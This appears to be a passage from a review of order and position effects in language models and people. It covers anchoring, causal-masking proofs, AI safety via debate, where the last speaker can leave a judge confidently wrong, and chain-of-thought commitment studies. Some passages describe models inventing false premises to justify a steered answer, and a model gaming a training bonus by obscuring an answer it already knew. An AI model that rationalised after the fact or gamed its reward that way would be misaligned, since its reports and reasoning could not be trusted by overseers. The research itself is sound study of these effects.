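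Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, compared how the timing of judgments affects people and language models. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. Readers rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or also after the first part. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 120 participants, including judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each produced 720 final ratings under matching instructions.

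The table gives the average final rating with the incriminating part last, minus the average with it first. Positive numbers mean recency.

| Reader | One rating, at the end | Also a rating after the first part |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

People showed recency even when they gave only one rating, which fits the belief-adjustment model if a criminal case counts as complex. Adding an intermediate rating roughly doubled the gap in guilt ratings between the two orders, as a shift towards step-by-step processing would. The gap also grew in both language models. But GPT-4o's guilt ratings rose with an intermediate rating whichever part came last, from 3.54 to 4.24 with the exonerating part last and from 4.77 to 6.04 with the incriminating part last. The contrast assumption doesn't predict a rise in both orders, and people's average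 ratings didn't show one.

Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) started from the finding that people's bias depends on whether they update during the evidence or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, they examined many language models for the same pattern. (The query in the title is the experimenter's request for a judgment, not a silent question to memory.) The models diverged from the human pattern, and newer models had stronger position effects than their predecessors.

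That conflicts with Bessis and colleagues' finding that the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. But they tested two models from one company on six cases, which is weak evidence that order effects fade as models improve, and the broader comparison suggests the opposite. The belief-adjustment model may also describe poorly how a language model works. When the request for a judgment comes at the end, all the evidence is still in the input, so the language model doesn't need to carry a running belief from item to item. When the request comes earlier, the language model's first rating becomes part of the input and can influence its second.

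### Causal masking and the case for inevitable primacy

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens, in proportions known as attention weights. A *causal mask* limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. The first word of a text can therefore affect how the model processes everything after it, while the last word affects only what the model writes next.

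Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that this asymmetry makes certain biases mathematically unavoidable. They make three assumptions:

1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some attention to an earlier one.
2. No token gives attention to a later one.
3. The output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

They define the positional privilege of position $j$ as the total attention it receives, across all layers, from itself and later positions. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, then in a model with $L$ layers and $n$ tokens

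$$\Phi(j) = L\left(\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For four tokens and one layer, the total attention each token receives is, in order, 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The first token receives more than eight times as much as the last, and the difference between their totals grows roughly with the logarithm of the text's length.

According to Theorem 1, any model that satisfies the three assumptions has at least one input whose reversal changes the probability of some output. The proof starts from a lemma that earlier positions always have more privilege. Its next step is that if reversal never mattered, the output would depend only on which tokens were present, which contradicts the third assumption.

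**Anchoring.** This is the pull of an irrelevant starting number on a later estimate. Theorem 2 gives a lower limit on the information the estimate $\hat{y}$ carries about the anchor $a$, given the question $q$:

$$I(\hat{y}; a \mid q) \ge I_{\min} > 0$$

The reasoning is that the question's tokens give some attention to the anchor, so a trace of it reaches the answer.

**The cost of removing the bias.** One way to cancel order effects is to run the model on every possible order and average the results. Theorem 3 states that doing this exactly takes $n!$ runs for $n$ items. Five arguments need 120 runs and ten need 3,628,800. Sampling $k$ random orders is much cheaper and leaves an expected error of at most

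$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad C \le \frac{1}{2}$$

where $C$ is the standard deviation of the model's probability across orders. To bring the error down to 0.01, the formula requires 2,500 runs in the worst case, but only 100 if the probability typically varies by 0.1 from order to order. Chlon and colleagues, in *LLMs are Bayesian*, observed the same square-root decline in practice.

The third theorem is the most secure of the three, but it is narrower than it sounds. A user would shuffle whole arguments, not single words, so $n$ is usually small. With one argument per side, two runs cover every order. The factorial growth in the number of runs is specific to averaging over every order and doesn't rule out other remedies. Averaging also addresses position weighting but not crowding out.

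### Gaps in the proofs

Wu and colleagues define primacy bias as the size of the change when the input is reversed, regardless of direction, so a model that always favored the last item would count as having primacy bias. Theorem 1 establishes only order dependence, which follows almost directly from the third assumption, that position matters.

The lemma about privilege, which is meant to supply the direction, doesn't follow from the assumptions. Its proof compares the attention that positions $j$ and $k$ receive, and relies on an unstated assumption that tokens from $k$ onward give equal attention to both. For example, in a one-layer model with three tokens, the first can attend only to itself. Suppose the second gives 0.1 of its attention to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third gives 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself. The totals are 1.2, 1.7 and 0.1, so the middle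 token has the most privilege, even though the model obeys the causal mask.

Theorem 2 has a similar weakness. Later layers can discard information about an anchor, so a minimum amount of it in an intermediate state guarantees nothing about the final answer. Wu and colleagues estimate this minimum at 3.2 nats for a typical transformer, which they describe as a rough order of magnitude. Their experiments used one high and one low anchor for each question, and a choice between two values can carry at most about 0.69 nats.

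If the theorem held, it would matter for crowding out, because an early reason in favor of a launch would affect every later objection. But we couldn't tell from the inequality whether the objections became fewer, weaker or just different.

### Tests on 12 models and 464 people

The experiments are more informative about primacy than the proofs. Wu and colleagues gave 12 language models 200 estimation trials each, on questions such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica, with an irrelevant high or low number placed in one of eight sentences. Averaged across models, the number's effect on the estimates declined as its position moved from the first sentence to the last. An exponential curve fitted this decline better ($R^2$ = 0.89) than a power law (0.81) or a straight line (0.74). The models reported individually had anchoring rates between 38% and 51%. All of them, including GPT-4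 and Claude 3, are now several generations old.

This is evidence of primacy in one kind of task, but it doesn't show that the mask is the cause, since a preference learned in training could also decline with position. An average over 12 models can also hide exceptions.

In the first human experiment, 289 participants (after exclusions) estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile, and saw the anchor either before or after background information. The anchor shifted estimates more when it came first. Wu and colleagues report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, just inside the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that they derived from their theory. But the averages they give for the two groups (0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23) imply a difference of about 0.79, well above that range.

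The language model experiments contribute little to the predicted range. Its formula multiplies a scaling constant by $1 - e^{-\beta L}$, where $\beta$ = 0.0127 comes from those experiments and $L$ = 4 represents human working memory. That term is only about 0.05, so the constant must be between 7 and 11 to produce the prediction. Wu and colleagues calibrated the constant on earlier studies of human anchoring.

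In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering either a two-digit or a six-digit number. The heavier memory load increased the advantage of early anchors over late ones. This advantage was smaller in people with better working memory, at 0.61 standard deviations in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest. Both experiments fit the idea that people have trouble giving later information enough weight when their working memory is limited. Hogarth and Einhorn's model would also predict primacy here, because participants made one judgment at the end of a short, simple sequence. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a language model has no comparable shortage of working memory, so the human results can't validate a theorem about masks.

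### Does "inevitable" survive?

MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) describes an MIT analysis that reached a more qualified conclusion about the same mechanism. According to this analysis, causal masking biases a model towards the beginning of its input even when the data contain no such bias, and additional layers amplify the effect. But positional encodings, which mark each token's position, can counteract it by linking words more strongly to their neighbors. Training data can add other biases. In retrieval experiments, accuracy was highest when the answer was at the beginning, fell towards the middle, and recovered somewhat near the end.

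Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, separated the effects of model design from those of training by training models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. The same transformer designs, GPT-2 and a small Llama, developed opposite position biases depending on the task. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order tended to begin with its first items. Models trained to repeat only the last few items before a cue recalled later items better. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks favored items at the beginning and end of the list.

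T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, learned to repeat the whole list without favoring its beginning. A recurrent network, which has no attention mask but also reads in sequence, did favor the beginning. Sequential reading therefore seems necessary for this form of primacy, as Wu and colleagues would expect. It isn't sufficient, since models with the same mask showed recency when trained to recall recent items. Recalling a list is also much simpler than weighing arguments.

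The order of evidence affects current models differently. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a biological hypothesis after a series of experimental results, and moved the same results to different positions. Four models showed primacy, Claude Opus 5 and one model the researchers had trained showed recency, and GPT-5.6-sol had no clear order effect. The largest primacy bias among the researchers' trained models was about 1 deciban, enough to move a belief from 50% to about 56%. Letting a model reason in text before it answered reduced primacy by about half a deciban.

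Other experiments leave the same impression of variety:

- *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found primacy in Google's Gemma 4 across its test conditions, but the effect was about five times as large in some as in others.
- Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that models changed a belief less often when confirming evidence came first.
- In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated job candidates one at a time. When the order of the adjectives changed a rating, the models preferred candidates whose good qualities came last.
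- *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models switched from favoring early options to favoring late ones depending on how good the options were, which people don't do.
- Across several languages, *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found that position bias depended mainly on which model was reading.

Together, these results largely undermine the claim that primacy is inevitable. Any model that uses word order will be sensitive to order in some cases, and a causal mask probably adds some bias towards the beginning, but training and the task can outweigh or reverse that bias. Switching to a design without attention doesn't remove order effects either. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues compared four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models, which process text in sequence without the usual attention mechanism, and found that primacy and recency patterns differed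 from model to model in both groups.

### Feature debate and the advantage of speaking last

The belief-adjustment and masking accounts concern a reader who takes in a fixed text. In a debate the participants choose their arguments, and a later speaker can choose in light of what an earlier one has revealed. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this as a game with the following rules:

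1. A list of features describes the world, and both debaters know all their values. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the features.
2. Each debater gives an answer, without seeing the other's.
3. A random draw decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature at a time, with $N$ turns each. They can't lie, on the assumption that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check.
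4. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature, but doesn't allow for the fact that the debaters selected what to reveal.
5. A debater's score is the distance from the judge's final belief to the opponent's answer, minus the distance to the debater's own.

A staircase light with two switches is a small numerical example. The light is on if exactly one switch is up. In fact both are up, so it is off. The judge thinks each switch has a 10% chance of being up, independently of the other, so the judge's initial probability that the light is on is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each debater has one turn and can reveal the position of one switch or something irrelevant, such as the color of the wall.

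Suppose the debater who wants a high probability speaks second. If the opponent has revealed that a switch is up, the judge's belief is 0.9, because the other switch is probably down. The second speaker then mentions the wall, which leaves the belief at 0.9. If the opponent has mentioned the wall, the second speaker reveals a switch, and the belief again ends at 0.9.

Now suppose the debater who wants a low probability speaks second. If the opponent reveals a switch, the second speaker reveals the other one, and the belief drops to 0. The opponent's best move is therefore to reveal something irrelevant. The second speaker does the same, and the belief stays at 0.18.

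The judge ends at 0.9 or 0.18 depending only on who speaks last. The general reason is an inequality that holds for any function of two choices:

$$\max_x \min_y \varphi(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x \varphi(x,y)$$

On the left, the player who wants a high value chooses first and the opponent responds. On the right, the opponent chooses first. Choosing second can never hurt a player in this game, because that player can adapt to the first player's choice.

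Kovařík and Carey prove that when a random draw decides the order, the best answers are exactly those between the two outcomes, here between 0.18 and 0.9. If both debaters pick answers in that range, the second speaker scores the distance between the two answers. For example, if the answers are 0.6 and 0.3 and the second speaker defends 0.6, the judge ends at 0.9 and the second speaker scores (0.9 − 0.3) − (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.3.

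### Why a large gain from reversing the order is a bad sign

The two outcomes are the ends of a range of width $\delta$. Every answer in that range is optimal for a debater, so the debate can't favor one over another. Even if the truth lies exactly in the middle, a debater can give an answer that is off by $\delta/2$ without losing anything on average. The worst-case error is therefore at least $\delta/2$. In the staircase case $\delta$ is 0.72, so the worst-case error is at least 0.36. It is actually 0.9, because the light is off and 0.9 is among the optimal answers.

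Tossing a coin to decide who speaks first makes the debate fair to both debaters, but the judge still ends up 90% confident in a false answer half the time. Kovařík and Carey conclude that designers should measure how much reversing the order changes the result, even if they plan to randomize the order. A large change means the debate probably tracks the truth poorly.

Measuring this advantage requires swapping the debaters' roles and having them generate new arguments. Reordering a finished transcript would show no effect, because the judge in this model reaches the same belief from the same set of revealed features, whatever their order. The advantage comes entirely from which arguments the debaters produce. It differs from crowding out because the side that speaks second ends up with the better selection of arguments.

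Passing the test proves much less than failing it. In one of Kovařík and Carey's cases, a claim is true only if every condition on a long list holds. All of them hold, but the debate ends before the honest debater can reveal them all. The judge considers the claim practically impossible whoever speaks last, so $\delta$ is 0 and the debate passes the test, even though the error is as large as it can be.

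A longer debate removes the last-mover advantage in the staircase example. With two turns each, either debater could reveal both switches without the other's help, and the judge would learn the truth. More generally, the judge learns the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that matter.

The advantage also disappears, even in a short debate, if the arguments are independent evidence. Each argument then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds, so each debater does best by presenting their strongest points, whatever the other does. The debate can still mislead the judge if it ends before every argument has been presented. Suppose the case for a launch has arguments of strength 3 and 1, the case against has three of strength 2, and each side has two turns. A judge with no initial leaning ends at even odds in both speaking orders. All five arguments together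 would give log-odds of 4 − 6 = −2, or a probability of about 12% for the launch.

Language models don't always add up evidence in this way. Igoe and colleagues tested whether a supporting and a refuting result together moved a model by the sum of their separate effects. The open model Qwen3, answering without visible reasoning and not trained to state accurate probabilities, was off by 7.54 decibans on average. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning to state accurate probabilities were off by less than 1 deciban. For judges like the untrained version, an argument's effect depends on what accompanies it even when the underlying evidence is independent, and a strategic last speaker might be able to exploit this.

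Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring and framing might give the first speaker an advantage in real debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges did favor the first speaker. This result shows that the judge's bias can outweigh the effect described by the inequality, but it doesn't refute the inequality, which assumes optimal debaters and a judge with no position weighting. The two effects could also offset each other in a role swap.

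The table sets out the direction each model predicts and the conditions for it.

| Model | Who has the advantage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment | Latest evidence | Mixed evidence, with a judgment after each item or a short series of complex items |
| Belief adjustment | Earliest evidence | Mixed evidence, with one judgment after a few simple items, or a sequence long enough for attention to fade |
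| Belief adjustment | Neither | Every item supports or opposes the claim, and all point the same way |
| Causal masking | Earliest text, according to Wu and colleagues, though their proof establishes only that order matters | Each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, and the output depends on position |
| Feature debate | Last speaker | Too few turns to reveal everything relevant, and arguments whose effect depends on what else the judge knows |
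| Feature debate | Neither | Independent arguments, or enough turns for either debater to reveal everything relevant |

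## Experiments on a single model's chain of thought

Several experiments have found that a model's final answer can be predicted from the first steps of its chain of thought. At least three things could produce this pattern.

The early text may steer the rest, so that a different opening would have led to a different answer. Crowding out would be a form of steering. The first steps and the answer may instead both follow from a prior leaning, like the one the model may have had towards the launch. Or the question may be easy, so that the model has the right answer immediately and the rest of its text makes no difference.

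Settling on an answer early is harmless if the question is easy. A model may also lean toward a wrong answer before it starts writing, and changing the first step of its reasoning wouldn't correct that. The order of the text is itself a cause of the answer only if the earlier steps steer the later ones.

Most of the experiments use mathematics, science or logic questions with one correct answer. The steps in the chain of thought are calculations and inferences rather than arguments for and against a position. These experiments can show how tightly early text constrains later text, but not whether the model leaves out arguments for one side.

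### Replacing the first step

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, solve 60 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. The researchers counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. To see which answer the first step supported, they ended the reasoning there and made the model answer immediately.

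When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. The correlation between getting the early answer right and getting the final one right was 0.60. Liao and colleagues left out problems that a model always or never solved, and the drop appeared at every level of difficulty, so easy problems can't explain all of it. But the correlation was measured across different problems, and a problem that leads to bad first steps probably leads to other mistakes too. A first step can also run to thousands of tokens and contain most of the solution, so we would expect it to predict the final answer.

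The researchers then altered correct finished solutions by removing the sentences that revealed the answer and changing any remaining copies of the answer by 1 or 10. They put the altered text at the start of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively", and let the model continue. The DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the unaltered text and 28.5% with the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

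This is a large causal effect, but the inserted "first step" is a nearly complete solution with a wrong result. The experiment measures how much a model relies on a worked solution in its own reasoning, which is quite different from how one opening idea shapes the ideas that follow.

LaBoR, a benchmark from the same paper, comes closer. It pairs 53 hard problems with bad first steps that the 7B DeepSeek model had written. The researchers inserted these steps into the reasoning part of each model's output, so that the model would treat them as its own. Most of the eight open models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower.

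So a genuine bad start reduced accuracy far less than an altered solution did, partly because the models had less accuracy to lose. Even the best of them solved only 47.2% of these problems. But the benchmark includes only first steps from which both a 7B and a 14B model failed to recover, which should make it harsher than a typical bad start. The modest losses suggest that much of the original correlation came from differences between problems rather than from the first step itself.

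More training in reasoning didn't reliably help models recover from a bad start. Other developers had further trained two models from the same 32B model. Both did much better than the original from scratch, but they lost 9.4 and 9.5 points when given a bad start, compared with 3.7 for the original.

Liao and colleagues also propose a fix. The model writes 64 openings of 512 tokens each, and a separate reward model, trained to score mathematical reasoning, rates them. The model then finishes only the best 16 and takes a majority vote of their answers. Across four models, average accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the accuracy with 64 full solutions, using less than 30% of the tokens.

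The method avoids bad openings but doesn't make a model better at recovering from one. It also needs a scorer that can identify a good opening. For advice about a launch, a scorer might well rate a confident case for one side higher, and selecting on those ratings could then make the final list of reasons more lopsided.

### Corrupting a step partway through

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written reasoning constrains its answer at different points in the chain. They took chains of at least three steps that had reached the right answer and corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The corruptions included changed numbers, false premises and confident assertions of a wrong answer.

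The main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, with 21,238 continuations. The error carried through to the final answer in 3.9% of runs on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. In most of the other runs, the model either continued as if the error weren't there or explicitly corrected it.

The easy-question explanation fits the arithmetic result well, because the model reached the right answer almost regardless of the text. On harder questions, the same model depended on its text much more. Changing a number caused a wrong answer 3.9% of the time in grade-school problems and 64.5% of the time in a harder arithmetic task. Within the knowledge test, where every question had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts subject.

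Of the variation between runs that their statistical model could explain, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of corruption. When people labeled a random sample, the rate for the hard reasoning tasks fell from 44% to 24%, because the automatic labels had counted some correct answers as errors. The human-labeled rates were still lower for the knowledge test (15%) and grade-school arithmetic (zero).

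Training also matters. On the hard reasoning tasks, errors carried through in 65.5% of runs with Llama-3.1-8B but only 16.8% with a DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning. The samples aren't strictly comparable because Jia and Mu filtered the DeepSeek chains differently, but the gap is wide.

### Early position or more steps to go?

Earlier corruptions carried through more often across tasks, at a rate of 33.5% from the early position, 27.4% from the middle and 22.5% from the late one. This may reflect primacy, but also the larger number of steps after an early error, each of which can build on it. The rate rose from 19.7% with one or two steps remaining to 41.0% with nine or more.

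Comparing only cases with the same number of steps remaining doesn't fully solve the problem. If a chain has $n$ steps and the corruption falls a fraction $q$ of the way through, the number remaining is

$$r = (1-q)\,n$$

If three or four steps remain after the corruption, the whole chain has about four or five steps when the corruption came a quarter of the way through, six to eight when it came halfway, and 12 to 16 when it came three quarters of the way through. Longer chains tend to come from harder questions, so holding the number of remaining steps fixed removes one confound but introduces another, difficulty. Among chains with three or four steps remaining, corruption in the middle position did the least damage. Jia and Mu attribute this departure from the overall trend to hard reasoning tasks in the late position. They conclude that position, steps remaining and difficulty all contribute,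 with difficulty the most important.

A cleaner experiment would keep the question the same, corrupt either the second or the sixth step, and require exactly four more steps in both cases. Difficulty would then be the same, though total length would still differ.

### Finding the point where the answer settles

Another approach leaves the reasoning intact and looks for the point of *commitment*, after which the eventual answer no longer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain after every sentence, forced an immediate answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in that answer after sentence $i$. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest jump in confidence:

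$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence starts at 0.20 and goes to 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90 over four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence jumps the most. The largest jump could be towards an answer that the model later drops, but in practice confidence stayed high after the boundary.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on two sets of mathematics problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions. On one of the mathematics sets, gpt-oss-20b's answer tended to emerge suddenly, with the largest jump typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%.

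These percentages cover only some questions, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed most of the easy questions and many where the model had settled on an answer before it started reasoning. The remaining chains show that models don't always commit at the outset. Some went through one or more other confident guesses before the final answer, and these were more than twice as long as chains that went straight to it.

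After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and rechecking their work, but this rarely affected the answer. This matters for crowding out because an objection can appear in the text and still have no influence if it comes after the answer has settled. Counting the reasons on each side would not reveal this.

Scalena and colleagues also corrupted numbers before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model still had the whole first part intact when the changes came after the boundary. When they came before it, the researchers removed the rest of the chain, so the model had only the corrupted text.

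Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, used a similar method but kept the chains that Scalena and colleagues excluded. They cut each chain at 11 evenly spaced points, from before the first word to the end, and sampled several immediate answers at each point. The share of these answers that matched the final answer, measured across the points, is the chain's confidence trajectory. They called a chain prematurely confident if the rank correlation between this share and the position in the chain was below 0.4.

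Prematurely confident chains contained more reasoning flaws, according to an audit by OpenAI's o3-mini. The tests used two 32B models on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Flaws per chain, premature confidence | Flaws per chain, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Legal reasoning (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories and puzzles (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

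The difference is large only for the commonsense questions. The flaw most relevant to crowding out is ignoring strong evidence for a different answer, which was 4.5 times as common in prematurely confident chains on the legal questions. But the measure doesn't isolate early commitment. Rank correlation is low for a trajectory that stays near 95% throughout, but also for one that fluctuates between 20% and 50% because the model never settled on an answer.

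The audit may also have made mistakes. Gai and colleagues illustrate the most common flaw it found, a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, with a question about which idea a man named James might *not* like. The model wrote that James would probably favor "control model" and then answered "manual". As described, the answer is consistent with the reasoning, since an idea James would favor is the wrong choice.

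### Leanings that precede the text

Scalena and colleagues, like Gai and colleagues, infer commitment from the answers a model gives when interrupted. Other researchers have looked for a leaning toward an answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple linear probe could predict the final answer from activations recorded before the model had written any reasoning.

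The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction the probe had found, which could change the final answer. When they pushed a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made up false premises to support it, and sometimes gave reasons from which the answer didn't follow. This is the strongest evidence for a prior leaning, because the question stayed the same and changing the activations changed both the answer and the reasons. It doesn't show that the model stores a finished answer. The researchers think the probe more likely picks up task-relevant concepts that are enough to determine the answer.

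*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a question that models often get wrong: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B chose walking in 194 of 210 runs. Giving it a large reasoning budget hardly helped, and it answered wrong every time when the required answer format had an early slot for the recommended action.

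To look for an early leaning, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B stated its choice, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six runs that ended with the right answer. This suggests that the model leaned towards walking even in those five runs, and that its reasoning overcame the leaning.

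The samples are small, and by that point the model had usually written a lot of reasoning. At the very start of the response, the oracle read "walk" in only six of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", and the rise from there wasn't statistically significant. The readings also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to the oracle. The results are consistent with a leaning that existed from the start, but also with one that grew as the model wrote.

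Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether a stronger leaning goes with more one-sided reasoning. They measured the leaning from the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice answers without any reasoning. If option $i$ has probability $P_i$, the normalized entropy over $n$ options is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i$$

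Lower entropy means a stronger leaning toward one option. With two options, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of about 0.47. The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, mostly on commonsense questions.

When Mistral-7B had a stronger leaning, it wrote shorter explanations with less justification for rejecting the other options. Of the results from these studies, this is the closest to evidence of crowding out, because it concerns the model's reasoning about the options it rejected. But the researchers didn't manipulate the order of reasons, and the correlation could arise because a model has less need to discuss the alternatives when the question is easy.

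They also found that when Mistral-7B started out confident in an answer, it tended to keep that answer whether it was right or wrong. This helps separate the effect of the model's initial leaning from the effect of easy questions, since a question's ease can explain confidence in a right answer but not in a wrong one.

Wan and colleagues also gave each model explanations written by another model that supported a different answer from its own. Given Mistral-7B's explanations on commonsense questions, OLMo2-7B adopted the answer they supported 77.6% of the time when its prior leaning was weak, but only 50% when it was strong. Both the explanations and the prior leaning therefore affected the answer. However, the researchers couldn't assign leanings at random, so questions with strong leanings may also differ in other ways.

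### Deciding before or after reasoning

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. They had models reason and then decide in one condition, and decide and then give their reasons in the other. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

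Another language model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, which concern outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, which concern rules and duties such as fairness. The consequentialist share exceeded the deontological share by an average of 0.230 when the decision came first and 0.052 when the reasons came first. If every reason belongs to one of the two kinds, about 62% were consequentialist in the first case and 53% in the second. By this average, reasoning before a decision was very slightly more consequentialist than deontological, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mainly deontological.

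The decisions changed too. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one 64% of the time if they decided first and 79% if they reasoned first. At least some of the choices weren't fixed before the models started writing, because fixed choices would have been the same in both conditions.

So models that decided first gave more reasons about outcomes but saved the larger group less often. Samway and colleagues suggest that the immediate choice draws on associations from training, such as those with a person's age or occupation, and that the model then constructs a justification. The models also made different choices in the two conditions, and having different choices to justify could explain part of the change in reasons. Comparing only reasons given for the same choice in the same dilemma would remove that difference.

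This experiment cleanly manipulates whether the answer or the reasons come first, but not the order of reasons for and against. It shows that what a model writes first can change which kinds of reasons it produces, though not that giving reasons for one option makes it produce fewer for the other.

### The hypothesis lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn the steering idea into a formal model. Given a question $q$, the language model first picks a hypothesis $h_0$ at random according to its initial probabilities. It then writes each piece of reasoning $R_t$ with that hypothesis and all the earlier reasoning in view:

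$$h_0 \sim P(\cdot \mid q), \qquad R_t \sim P(\cdot \mid q, h_0, R_1, \dots, R_{t-1})$$

Text that agrees with the model's first hypothesis, $h_0$, becomes more likely, and the model's stated confidence depends on how coherent its reasoning is. More reasoning therefore raises confidence, but whether the answer is right depends only on $h_0$. From this, the paper derives a growing gap between confidence and accuracy. The derivation assumes that a model rarely contradicts $h_0$, which an experiment would need to establish.

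It also doesn't clearly distinguish between opening words that steer the model and a leaning the model already had. Replacing the opening words should free the model from $h_0$ if $h_0$ exists only in those words, but not if it exists in the activations beforehand. Hiremath and Hiremath identify $h_0$ with the first few tokens of the reasoning, but their experiment doesn't replace those tokens.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions with four amounts of reasoning, three times each. Only 574 of 1,368 responses, which include runs of a larger model, could be scored. Accuracy was 46.1% with no reasoning, 73.2% with a little, 65.3% with a moderate amount and 73.9% with a lot. Under strict lock-in, accuracy shouldn't have changed. The gap between average confidence and accuracy should have grown with more reasoning, but it fell from 0.49 to about 0.25.

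The paper's calibration figures have a more basic problem. Calibration error averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of responses with similar confidence. It can never be smaller than the overall difference, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the overall figure but not in the average of absolute values:

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Bigr|$$

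Here $n_m$ is the number of responses in group $m$, and $N$ is the total. For responses without reasoning, Hiremath and Hiremath report a calibration error of 0.044 and an overall gap of 0.49. These figures can't both be right if they come from the same responses.

Some errors did persist. For example, the model gave the same wrong answer to a logic question with full confidence, both without reasoning and after a little reasoning. Lock-in is still a reasonable description of cases like this, but the experiment gives little support for it as a general account.

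### Training against premature confidence

Gai and colleagues tried to change the habit through training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with known answers rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever its reasoning. They added a term that favors chains in which the right answer becomes more likely as the reasoning proceeds.

At six evenly spaced points, from before the reasoning to its end, they measure how often an immediate answer is correct. These six shares form a vector $c$, and the penalty is

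$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6)$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength. Training subtracts $P$ from the usual learning signal. If the shares rise steadily from 0 to 1, the sum is −0.70, which works as a bonus. If they are flat, it is zero.

Because the weights add up to zero, a chain that had the right answer all along gets the same adjustment as one that never found it, though the ordinary reward is still higher for the first. But a model could in principle earn the bonus on an easy question by writing an opening that obscured an answer it already knew.

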